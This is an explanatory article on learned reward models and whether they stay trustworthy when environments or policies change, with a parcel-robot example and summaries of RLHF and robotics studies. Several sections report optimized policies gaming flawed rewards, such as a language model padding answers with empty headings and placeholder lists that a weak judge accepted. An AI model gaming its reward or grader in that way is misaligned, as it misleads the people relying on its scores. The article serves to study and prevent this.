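# Checking whether a learned reward can be trusted in a new environment before optimizing it there

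## What a learned reward is and why it can fail in a new environment

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number attached to each thing the program does, so choosing the reward defines the task. A rule for computing the reward is easy to write down for many games, but not for most practical tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a designer would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensors. Designers therefore often collect human judgments or demonstrations and fit a function to them. That function is a learned reward, and the network that computes it is a reward model.

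A learned reward is usually based on evidence from one setting, but people then want to use it in another, such as when a robot moves to a new building or a chatbot gets new users and tools. If the reward is wrong in the new setting, a system trained to maximize it will pursue outcomes that it mistakenly scores highly. So it matters how much people can find out about the reward in the new setting before training a system on it.

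### States, actions, return and regret

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Take an office robot that carries parcels. Its state is its position and what stands around it, and its actions are its moves. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state: on a dry floor "forward" nearly always takes the robot forward, while on a wet floor it sometimes slips sideways. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

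G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot can leave a parcel at the recipient's desk (A), at reception (B) or in the open loading bay (C), each two moves away. The true reward, which expresses what the office staff want, is 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, and the robot receives it on the second move. With γ = 0.9, the three deliveries have returns of 9, 5.4 and 0. Regret is the true return lost by following one policy instead of a better one, so a policy that always goes to B has a regret of 3.6 against one that always goes to A. If returns are random, regret is calculated from expected returns.

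### Three ways to learn a reward

The simplest method is regression on scores. People rate examples, and a model learns to predict the ratings, typically by minimizing squared error. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained a reward model for chatbot replies this way, using helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. But people are not very consistent when they give absolute scores. Christiano's group found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores, particularly in simulated robotics.

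Hence the second method, pairwise preferences. A person sees two clips of behaviour, or two replies, and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these choices to a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two options, then

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

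If two clips have equal rewards, each has a one-half probability of being chosen. If one clip's reward is higher by 1, its probability of being chosen is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The Elo system in chess works on the same principle, using the gap between two ratings to predict who wins. With 700 human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on the true reward on most of their simulated robotics tasks.

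The formula uses only differences between scores, so the comparisons cannot fix the scores' absolute level. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that, for language models, adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A reply that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. Scores from regression do not have this problem.

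The evidence is mixed on whether predicting comparisons or predicting scores works better. In simulated robotics, Christiano's group got much better results from predicting comparisons, probably because the scale of the rewards varied widely. On Atari games, neither method was consistently ahead. Wang's group collected ratings and preferences for the same replies and trained both kinds of model. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, regression on helpfulness reached 93.0% and Bradley-Terry models trained from scratch reached 91.5% to 92.7%. The gap is small, and for language models the choice of method seems to matter less than the quality of the labels.

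The third method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator is acting well according to some unknown reward and infers that reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the maximum-entropy version, in which the probability of a demonstrated trajectory τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)) and training looks for the R that makes the demonstrations most probable. The alternative is to copy the demonstrator's actions directly, but *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) notes that a copied policy remains tied to the dynamics it came from, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. For example, if a delivery robot has memorized "left at the printer" and somebody moves the printer, the robot will go the wrong way,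 but a reward for putting parcels on the right desk will still make sense.

Many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Some differences between them are harmless, since potential shaping (adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward) leaves the best policies unchanged. But the rewards can also differ in ways that matter. For example, if every demonstration ends at A, the data don't show whether B is better than C.

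### A language model in the same terms

The scheme carries over to language models with little change. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state, the whole reply as the action, and the language model as the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the differences from ordinary control: one prompt and one reply make a complete episode, the reply does not determine the next prompt, and the reward applies to the reply as a whole, usually without discounting. In the vocabulary of *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this is a contextual bandit, a decision process that lasts one step.

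Engineers usually build the reward model by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a single number. They then train the reward model on pairs of replies with the Bradley-Terry formula. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard.

Treating a language model's reply as a single step is a simplification. In a long conversation, or when the model uses tools, a reply affects what the user writes or the tool returns next. The model's environment then has dynamics, much like the robot's, and the reward has to be accurate in situations created by earlier replies.

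### Four kinds of change

A new environment can differ from the original in several ways, and a learned reward may remain reliable under one change but not another. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split a single step of interaction into the parts that generate it, including the starting state, the observation and the dynamics, and ask which part has changed. In the benchmarks and experiments they examined, the ranking of methods varied with the part that changed. They conclude that robustness to one change does not establish robustness to the others. They study policies, but the same caution seems right for rewards, for which four changes are worth distinguishing.

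| Change | Parcel robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| New dynamics | The floor is slippery, or the corridor to A is closed | Tools return errors, or users react differently to the same reply |
| New starting situations | Trips begin in the basement instead of the lobby | Legal questions make up a larger share of the prompts |
| New kinds of content | Glass doors and crates that no labelled clip showed | A language or file format that no labelled pair contained |
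| Optimization itself | Training sends the robot to places it had rarely visited | Replies grow longer or stranger than those people compared |

The first two changes can leave every single step familiar. What shifts is how often each step occurs, so that an old mistake that hardly mattered comes to matter a great deal. New content is different, because there the network has to extrapolate. (People's wishes may change too, but then the old labels are simply out of date and somebody has to collect new ones.)

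Unlike the other changes, optimization alters only the policy and leaves the environment as it was, so Wibowo's group do not count it as a distribution shift. But it does change the reward model's inputs, and Ackermann and colleagues do call it a distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result the reward-model generalization gap, which is the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimized policy's output.

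The fourth change is worth separating from the other three because a developer can't sample it in advance. The others can be sampled by driving the old robot around the new building or collecting prompts from the new users. For the fourth, the relevant situations are those that the trained policy will produce, and that policy depends on the reward, so collecting the sample requires first doing the training that the check should precede. A sample from the old policy is a poor substitute because an optimizer searches for high scores, including those that are high by mistake. If one reply in 10,000 gets a wildly inflated score, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of containing one, but an optimizer may well find it.

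Collecting more data of the old kind does not remove the problem either. In the standard procedure, people compare replies from the initial model, and the reward model is fitted to those replies as closely as possible. Ackermann's group show that after the first policy update, the best fit is generally different, even with unlimited old comparisons. They assume that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgment exactly, which is surely realistic. They propose reweighting each old comparison by how much more or less likely the current policy is than the initial model to produce its two replies. This requires the current policy's probabilities, so it can correct the reward model during training but cannot serve as a check beforehand. Developers also commonly penalize the policy for moving away from the initial model, which limits how far the replies can drift but does not show whether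 the reward is right about the replies the policy still produces.

Optimizing a learned reward can make it fail even without a change in environment. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gave their system labels only at the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, which stayed the same throughout, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

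### The usual test and its two errors

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. It often takes a lot of compute, and it can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

A false negative occurs when the reward is right but the training algorithm fails to find a good policy for it. For example, a robot might wander about the lobby because training failed, and an observer might wrongly blame the reward.

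False positives are more worrying here. Gleave's group imagine a user who prefers A to B to C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. In the parcel office, suppose the learned reward is 10 for A, 0 for B (reception) and 6 for C (the loading bay). The trained robot takes every parcel to A, the right desk, so its regret is zero and the observer approves the reward. Then builders close the corridor to A. A policy trained on the same reward now takes parcels to the loading bay, for a true return of 0, when reception would have given 5.4. The learned reward ranked B and C in the wrong order from the start, but the robot's behaviour could not show this while A was within reach.

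Gleave's group also give an example in which every destination stays reachable. On a small grid, two of their reward functions have the same best policy when every move goes in the intended direction. When there is a serious risk of slipping, the best policy for one of them accepts a penalty of 1 for a detour to avoid falling into a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. Someone who observed only the non-slippery grid could easily think the two rewards were equivalent.

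A test based only on outputs gives information only about the transitions it visits. A second policy may not visit the same transitions, even in the same environment, since a policy trained from scratch on a frozen reward can do badly where the policy trained alongside that reward did well. Running the rollout test in the new environment would reveal more, but that means optimizing the reward there before knowing whether it can be trusted.

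### What "trustworthy" means

A learned reward is trustworthy in an environment if any policy it ranks above another is better, or only slightly worse, under the true reward. Formally, whenever policy π₁ has a higher expected learned return than π₂, the true expected return of π₁ is at least that of π₂ minus a small tolerance ε.

The tolerance is necessary. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies the version without it, where raising the learned return can never lower the true return. If all stochastic policies are allowed, this holds only when the two rewards rank every policy identically or when one of them is constant. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. When two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the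 other.

Villin and colleagues use a narrower standard. They measure the worst regret of the learned reward's optimal policy over a set of possible dynamics. With the corridor open, the faulty parcel reward passes because its best policy goes to A, but it fails if the set includes a building where the corridor is closed. It fails the pairwise standard in both buildings because it ranks C above B, at a loss of 5.4. The pairwise standard is stricter than a developer needs if training always reaches the optimum, but training often doesn't, and then the order of the suboptimal policies also matters.

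A small average error on old data guarantees neither. Suppose a test set holds 100 recorded deliveries, of which 98 went to A, one to B and one to C. The faulty reward is exactly right on 98 of them and off by 6 on the other two, so its average error is 0.12 on a scale of 10. Almost any developer would accept that error, yet with the corridor closed this reward leads to the worst delivery available. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme case, in which a reward and its negative can be made arbitrarily close by shrinking the reward, yet they rank all policies in opposite order.

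A stand-in reward can also fail when it correlates with the true reward on old data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examined stand-in rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and chatbot training. In all four settings, the stand-in correlated with the true reward on the initial policy's behaviour. In the traffic simulation, for example, the stand-in was average speed and the true aim was short commutes, and the two went together under ordinary human driving. Optimizing each stand-in without restraint broke the correlation and reduced the true reward below what the initial policy had achieved.

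## Recorded failures of learned rewards outside their training conditions

The parcel office is an invented example, but researchers have measured similar failures in grid worlds, simulated robots, real robot arms and language models. Most of the experiments use a known stand-in for the true reward so that researchers can measure the learned reward's error. The failures have three main causes. The reward may depend on a cue that tracked the true reward only in training, the training data may not cover the situations that a new policy reaches, or the reward model may receive content unlike anything in its data. Some learned rewards have transferred well, and those cases help show what determines whether a reward transfers.

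### A cue that held only in training

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give the clearest example in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They used a very small grid world, which the program receives as an 11-by-11-pixel greyscale image. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. They recorded an expert policy's moves and trained a network by regression to predict the true reward of each move from the images before and after it. The labels contained no human error, so these were about the easiest conditions a learned reward could have, and the network's output closely matched the true reward on the expert's moves.

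They then computed a saliency map, which gives the gradient of the output with respect to each input pixel, or how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The environment's own code finds the block in the "before" image and checks whether the agent covers it in the "after" image. But the learned reward was sensitive almost only to the "after" image. This suggested that the network was using a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere after the move and 1 if none is. With exactly one block on the grid, the two rules always agree, because the block disappears from view only when the agent covers it.

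A saliency map can suggest such a hypothesis but not confirm it, so Michaud and colleagues tested it on images they drew by hand. When they removed the block, the learned reward was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they put blocks in both corners and the agent on one of them, the reward was close to 0 instead of 1. With many blocks on the grid, it was negative.

Michaud's group next built a working environment with a goal in each corner. The learned reward now gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere, yet a policy trained on it earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward. This is probably because covering one of two goal blocks still leaves fewer in view, so reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The group predict that if the environment also contained an object that deleted all the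 goal blocks, a policy trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of 0. They did not build this environment, but the prediction follows directly from the rule they had found.

They also fitted rewards to two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. They blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the output changed. It changed most when they blurred the ball in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest updates the displayed score on the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later, so a network could predict the reward from a change in the digits only in Seaquest. When they removed the score display, the Breakout outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest outputs became much noisier.

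Without the display, the return of policies trained on the learned Seaquest reward fell from 712 to 540. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse, falling from 1,746 to 934. The learned reward's policies therefore went from 41% of the true-reward return to 58%, even though the reward had lost its main cue. In Breakout, where the learned reward's outputs had not changed, the figure went from 39% to 35%. Saliency maps therefore seem good at finding a suspicious cue but poor at predicting how much harm it will do.

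### Training data that missed where a new policy goes

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied failures in an unchanged environment by relearning, which means freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is roughly its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A "sampler" policy trained on the current reward model and produced short clips. Simulated judges compared the clips, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn true rewards into preferences. The reward model and the sampler then trained further, and the process continued for 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons.

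The experimenters kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied only how much the sampler trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each amount, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen reward, for a total of 50 relearning runs. With more training, the samplers performed better but the new policies performed worse.

The mix of clips may explain this. With 8 million steps, most clips showed good running, while with 1 million they were spread more evenly from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a reward model that has rarely compared bad running with slightly better running cannot guide a new policy well, because the policy starts out moving at random. They did not test this separately. If they are right, the usual practice of judging a reward by the policy trained alongside it would be misleading here,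 since it would favour the reward least fit for reuse.

In a 10-by-10 grid with one rewarded corner, however, McKinney's group found no significant increase in relearning failures as the sampler trained longer, although the learned reward moved further from the true reward by a standard distance measure. They suggest that in such a simple world the sampler either finds the best policy or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

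Another of their tasks, which shows the mechanism more directly, uses a 20-by-20 grid of two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The true reward ranges from −1 to +10 and favours staying in the inner room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room. The network received each cell as a separate label, with no information about which cells were neighbours, so the rewards it assigned to unvisited cells were largely arbitrary. Sometimes one of these was higher than any in the inner room, and a new policy that optimized the learned reward would then head for that cell. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

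Averaging an ensemble of five reward models removed these failures, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Each model had trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, so the models tended to make errors in different places. If one model gives an outer cell a value of 15 and the other four give it 0, the average is 3, well below a value of 10 inside. The ensemble made almost no difference to the samplers, so evaluating only the samplers would have missed the benefit. Averaging helps only when the models make different errors, and both of these tasks are much simpler than most practical ones.

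For language models, the best-known early measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the gold model. They then optimized against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

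In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. (KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of replies have moved.) Their formulas are

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

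Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors overtake it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The experimenters chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

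Developers cannot use the formulas to predict the peak in advance, because α and β come from gold scores measured during optimization. However, Gao's group found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size. If this holds more widely, an ordinary validation score gives some indication of robustness, at least while the prompts stay the same.

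The same pattern has since appeared with a newer kind of reward. For open-ended questions, developers may write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This method closely resembles the reward models above, except that the judge is a general-purpose model that was not fitted to comparisons for the task.

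In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts, using rewards from GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, Qwen3-8B answered questions from a different benchmark, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. On the medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

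Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. Almost all of the training judge's errors were wrongful acceptances. At step 600, it accepted 43.4% of the science criteria against the stronger judge's verdict and wrongly rejected only 0.1%. The benchmark questions were new to the policy, but they stayed the same while the policy changed, so their novelty cannot explain why the gap grew.

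Most of these results come from single training runs, and the stronger judge also makes mistakes. If its errors grew as the policy adopted its new style, they could make its score fall while the other score rose, though a constant bias could not. The empty templates make this explanation less likely. Yang and colleagues also tried leaving a random selection of about half the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no shortcut raised the reward every time. This increased the 8-billion-parameter model's average late score by 7.0 points on science and 2.0 on medicine, but the scores still declined from their peaks.

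### Content the reward model had not met

In these cases the policy changed, but a reward model can also be applied to new tasks, objects or views before anyone optimizes it. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) separated a change of policy from a change of content, using Precog-RM, a model that predicts whether a language-model agent's run will succeed. A fixed text encoder turns each action and each environment response into a vector, and a small trained network combines these into one vector for the run. Precog-RM then compares that vector with the average vectors of a few labelled successes and failures on the same task, usually four of each.

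The data came from three language models attempting tasks in three agent benchmarks: τ²-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (calling software functions) and AgentClinic (simulated medical consultations). All results below are for tasks the network had not trained on. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance.

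Transfer to a new language model worked fairly well. After training on one model's runs, Precog-RM averaged 0.795 on the other models' runs, and training on two models raised this to 0.835 on the third. The figure for models it had trained on was about 0.86. Transfer to a new benchmark failed:

| Benchmark tested | Trained on that benchmark | Trained on one other benchmark | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
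| τ²-Bench | 0.923 | 0.763 to 0.796 | 0.829 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.879 | 0.745 to 0.777 | 0.807 |
| AgentClinic | 0.793 | 0.617 to 0.619 | 0.678 |

The untrained network used the same text encoder and labelled examples but had random weights, so training on another benchmark did worse than no training at all. Gill and colleagues conclude that this training overwrote useful structure in the encoder's vectors. Only the comparison with the untrained network shows that the learned part made the results worse, because an AUROC of 0.796 looks respectable by itself. Training on two other benchmarks instead of one helped little, but training on all three together worked almost as well as training on each separately.

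Image-based rewards for robots can fail in a similar way. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to open a box under two learned rewards. One was ReWiND, an existing model that judges progress from video, trained on a large robot dataset and five demonstrations of the task. The other was their own method, FLORA. They then kept both rewards fixed and trained new policies after moving the box, turning the camera or replacing the box with one of a different colour, texture and size. The table gives successes out of 20 attempts.

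| Setting | Training time | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original box | 20 minutes | 8 | 20 |
| Original box | 40 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| Box moved by 5 × 5 cm | 30 minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved by 10 × 10 cm | 30 minutes | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by about 45° | 30 minutes | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 30 minutes | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 30 minutes | 0 | 17 |

The new boxes opened on the same kind of hinge, so a person would consider the task the same. Yet after half an hour of training on them, ReWiND led to no successes, and neither did a bare signal for success or failure. Some of the ReWiND policies might have succeeded with a longer run, though 20 minutes was enough for 8 successes on the original box.

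New tasks are harder still. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) trained rewards that score how well a camera image matches a written goal. They trained on simulated expert demonstrations and held out three tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. In one test, the reward had to pick the better of two moments from random or mediocre attempts. The best training method, averaged over camera views, was right 76% of the time for the button, 67% for the drawer and 65% for the door. A second test checked whether the reward rose steadily as an expert carried out the task. The correlation was 0.95 for the button and 0.90 for the drawer, but only 0.07 for the door. The door had scored only slightly below the drawer on the first test, even though the reward barely tracked progress on it. They did not train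 policies on these rewards, so the effect on a policy's behavior is unknown.

### Cases where transfer worked

FLORA's results show that a learned reward can still work after quite large changes in conditions. FLORA tracks points on the gripper and the object in three dimensions, expresses them relative to the object, and passes them, rather than the image, to a short program that estimates progress. A change of colour or camera angle therefore alters the program's input much less than it alters the image. A language model writes the program and a numerical search tunes its constants, using five demonstrations. FLORA adds the progress estimate to a success signal by potential shaping, so an error in the estimate can slow learning but should not change which policy is best.

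In an earlier success with far more objects, Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, learned rewards for simulated robot tasks and used them to train new policies on objects not used in reward learning. They learned rewards on 74 objects and trained policies on 1,600 others for picking and placing. The numbers were 10 and 50 for turning taps, and 4 and 6 for cabinet doors. On the pick-and-place and tap tasks, the new policies did about as well as policies trained on rewards experts wrote by hand.

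Their method divides a task into stages, such as grasping an object and then bringing it to its goal. For each stage k, a classifier D learns to separate attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not. The reward is

R = k + ⅓ tanh(D)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the learned part can move the reward by at most a third in either direction, so a later stage always scores higher than an earlier one, however wrong the classifier is. However, the new task must supply a signal for which stage the robot has reached. When Mu and colleagues reduced picking and placing to a single stage, the reward no longer trained successful policies on new objects. The stage signal alone also had limited success, so the classifiers did contribute. A competing reward learned only from recorded data never led to a success in any of the three families.

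Mu's group also explain why some rewards have little to transfer. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's and uses its output as the reward. Once the agent imitates well, the classifier can no longer tell them apart and gives one half for both. (A related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, returns in the section on the EPIC distance, in a maze called PointMaze.)

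Precog-RM's predictions also remained useful for training a policy it had not trained on, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Gill's group used Precog-RM to stop some customer-service runs early and assign the predicted outcome as the reward. In one setting, this saved 47.3% of the computation and raised the success rate from 20.8% to 31.9%, compared with 35.0% using true rewards. With a looser threshold for stopping, the saving rose to 63.0% and the final success rate fell to 28.3%. So even where the reward model transferred, its errors did more harm when the policy relied on it more.

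### What the failures would have looked like beforehand

In most of the failures, the evidence from the original setting would have reassured a developer. The warning signs lay elsewhere:

| Failure | Evidence from the original setting | Warning available before training a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-block grid | Output matches the true reward | Wrong values on images with no block or two blocks |
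| HalfCheetah after 8 million steps | The sampler runs well | Few comparison clips show poor running |
| Two rooms | The sampler stays in the inner room | Some of the highest rewards are in cells with little data |
| Medical and science rubrics | Training reward of 95% to 98% | A stronger judge rejects many criteria that the training judge accepts |
| Agent runs on a new benchmark | AUROC of 0.79 to 0.92 | An untrained network does better on labelled runs |
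| Robot with a new box | 20 successes out of 20 | Poor ranking of labelled attempts on the new box |

The goal-block reward trained a good policy on the two-goal grid, even though its values there were wrong almost everywhere. Somebody who examined those values might well have rejected the reward. To avoid this mistake, a check has to test whether the errors change which behaviour scores best, as well as how large they are.

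A labelled sample that contains only successes can also mislead a developer into picking the worse reward. Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's program with an ordinary neural network trained on the same five demonstrations. On new successful attempts, the network's score rose with time slightly more consistently than the program's, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. But when the sample also included partial failures and random movements, the network's agreement with the correct ranking was only 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program.

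A sample that includes failures can be quite informative. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of several versions of a reward model on held-out simulated robot attempts, then trained policies on each version. The correlation between accuracy and the policies' performance was 0.83. The attempts came from the same tasks on which the policies later trained, so the result supports testing in the new environment but provides little evidence about tests in the old one. Even a good general-purpose model needs testing. Lee and colleagues tried 22 vision-language models on 2,831 real-robot attempts, and none did well across all the tasks.

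The rise and fall under optimization is the hardest failure to see in advance, because the bad replies may not exist yet. Best-of-n sampling gives a partial preview without any training. A developer can draw 1,000 replies to each prompt from the existing model, keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and ask people to judge only those winners. Gao and colleagues found that the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which makes the preview useful. But it can only find replies that the existing model occasionally produces. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step and can lead it to write replies that the original model might almost never have written, like the empty templates in the rubric study.

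## Checking what the training data could have determined

Several rewards may fit the training data equally well, so the first check, which needs no new data, is whether they disagree about what to do in the new environment. If they do, nothing in the training data supports one over another. In the parcel office, demonstrations that all end at the right desk (A) don't show whether reception (B) or the loading bay (C) is better. A developer can see this without visiting the new building, where the corridor to A is closed.

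Statisticians call a reward partially identifiable when even unlimited data of a given kind would leave more than one candidate. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity the common kinds of data leave. They consider every reward that would have produced the same data as the true reward and check whether all of them give the same result in the intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if they do, but otherwise more data of the same kind won't help. The analysis assumes unlimited data, a finite environment and a correct model of how people make their choices, so it describes the best case.

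### What each kind of data leaves open

| Data | What unlimited data would settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an expert who never errs | Which actions are best in the states the expert visits | How much worse the other actions are, and nearly everything about unvisited states |
| Demonstrations by an expert who errs in a known way | How much better one action is than another in every reachable state | Potential shaping, redistribution over next states (explained below), and unreachable transitions |
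| Noisy comparisons of fragments | The reward of every possible transition | Transitions that cannot occur in training |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Differences in return between trajectories | Potential shaping and unreachable transitions |
| Comparisons without any noise | The order of the options | The sizes of the differences between them |

A demonstrator who makes occasional mistakes is more informative than a perfect one. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its expected return), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose β is 1 and the expert chooses among deliveries to A, B and C, with returns of 9, 5.4 and 0. The expert then goes to B about once for every 37 trips to A, and to C about once for every 221 trips to B. These frequencies would reveal all the differences in value, but a developer would need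 about 8,000 demonstrations to expect a single trip to C. With a few hundred, the developer might be able to rank B above C only because C never appears. A perfect expert would never go to B or C, so its demonstrations would not show which of the two is worth more.

In theory, comparisons of fragments narrow down the reward the most. If people could compare a one-step clip with an empty clip, whose reward is zero, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the step's reward as log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of preferring the step. A preference of 88% would mean a reward of about 2. In practice, labellers don't see empty clips and usually compare clips of equal length. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the preferences between such clips. The constant is harmless if all episodes are equally long, but if the policy can end an episode early, a positive constant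 encourages it to continue and a negative one encourages it to stop.

Comparisons of whole trajectories don't show which step earned the reward. This ambiguity is potential shaping, so it doesn't change the best policy as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than perfect ones because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the error rate shows the size of the difference. Perfect comparisons of complete deliveries give only the order A, B, C, which isn't enough to judge a new route that ends at A half the time and at C the other half. If A is worth 10 and C is worth 0, this route is worth 5 on average, so going to B is better if B is worth 6 but worse if B is worth 4. The order is the same in both cases. The sizes inferred from noisy comparisons will be wrong, however, if real labellers' mistakes don't follow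 the Bradley-Terry curve.

Skalse and colleagues found that most of these data sources, with the main exception of noiseless comparisons, are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where people collected the data. So a reward can be adequate in that environment and still contain errors that appear only when the dynamics change.

### Redistribution over next states

When an action can lead to several next states, an expert's choice to take it depends on its average reward over those states, weighted by their probabilities. A redistribution over next states is any change to the reward that keeps this average the same for every state and action, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. For example, it can raise the reward for one next state if it lowers the reward for another.

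Suppose that at one corner of the office, "forward" takes the robot straight ahead half the time and sideways half the time. The true reward is 1 in both cases. A learned reward of 11 for going straight and −9 for going sideways has the same average, since 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−9) = 1. On a different floor, it doesn't:

| Probability of going straight | True average | Learned average |
|---|---|---|
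| 0.5 (training) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −7 |

If the robot could instead take a detour with a reward of 3, the detour would be the better choice on every floor. The learned reward correctly ranks the detour above "forward" in training but ranks "forward" higher when the probability is 0.9.

In their Theorem 4.2, Skalse's group prove that the error can be anything at all. Take any true reward, any training dynamics and any new dynamics, and pick an arbitrary number for each action whose next-state probabilities have changed. Some reward then fits the training data perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its averages in the new environment. The proof is short. In the example, the two learned rewards x and y must satisfy

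0.5x + 0.5y = 1 (to fit the training data)

0.9x + 0.1y = L (to give the chosen average L in the new environment)

These equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. An L of 9 gives 11 and −9, and an L of 100 gives 124.75 and −122.75.

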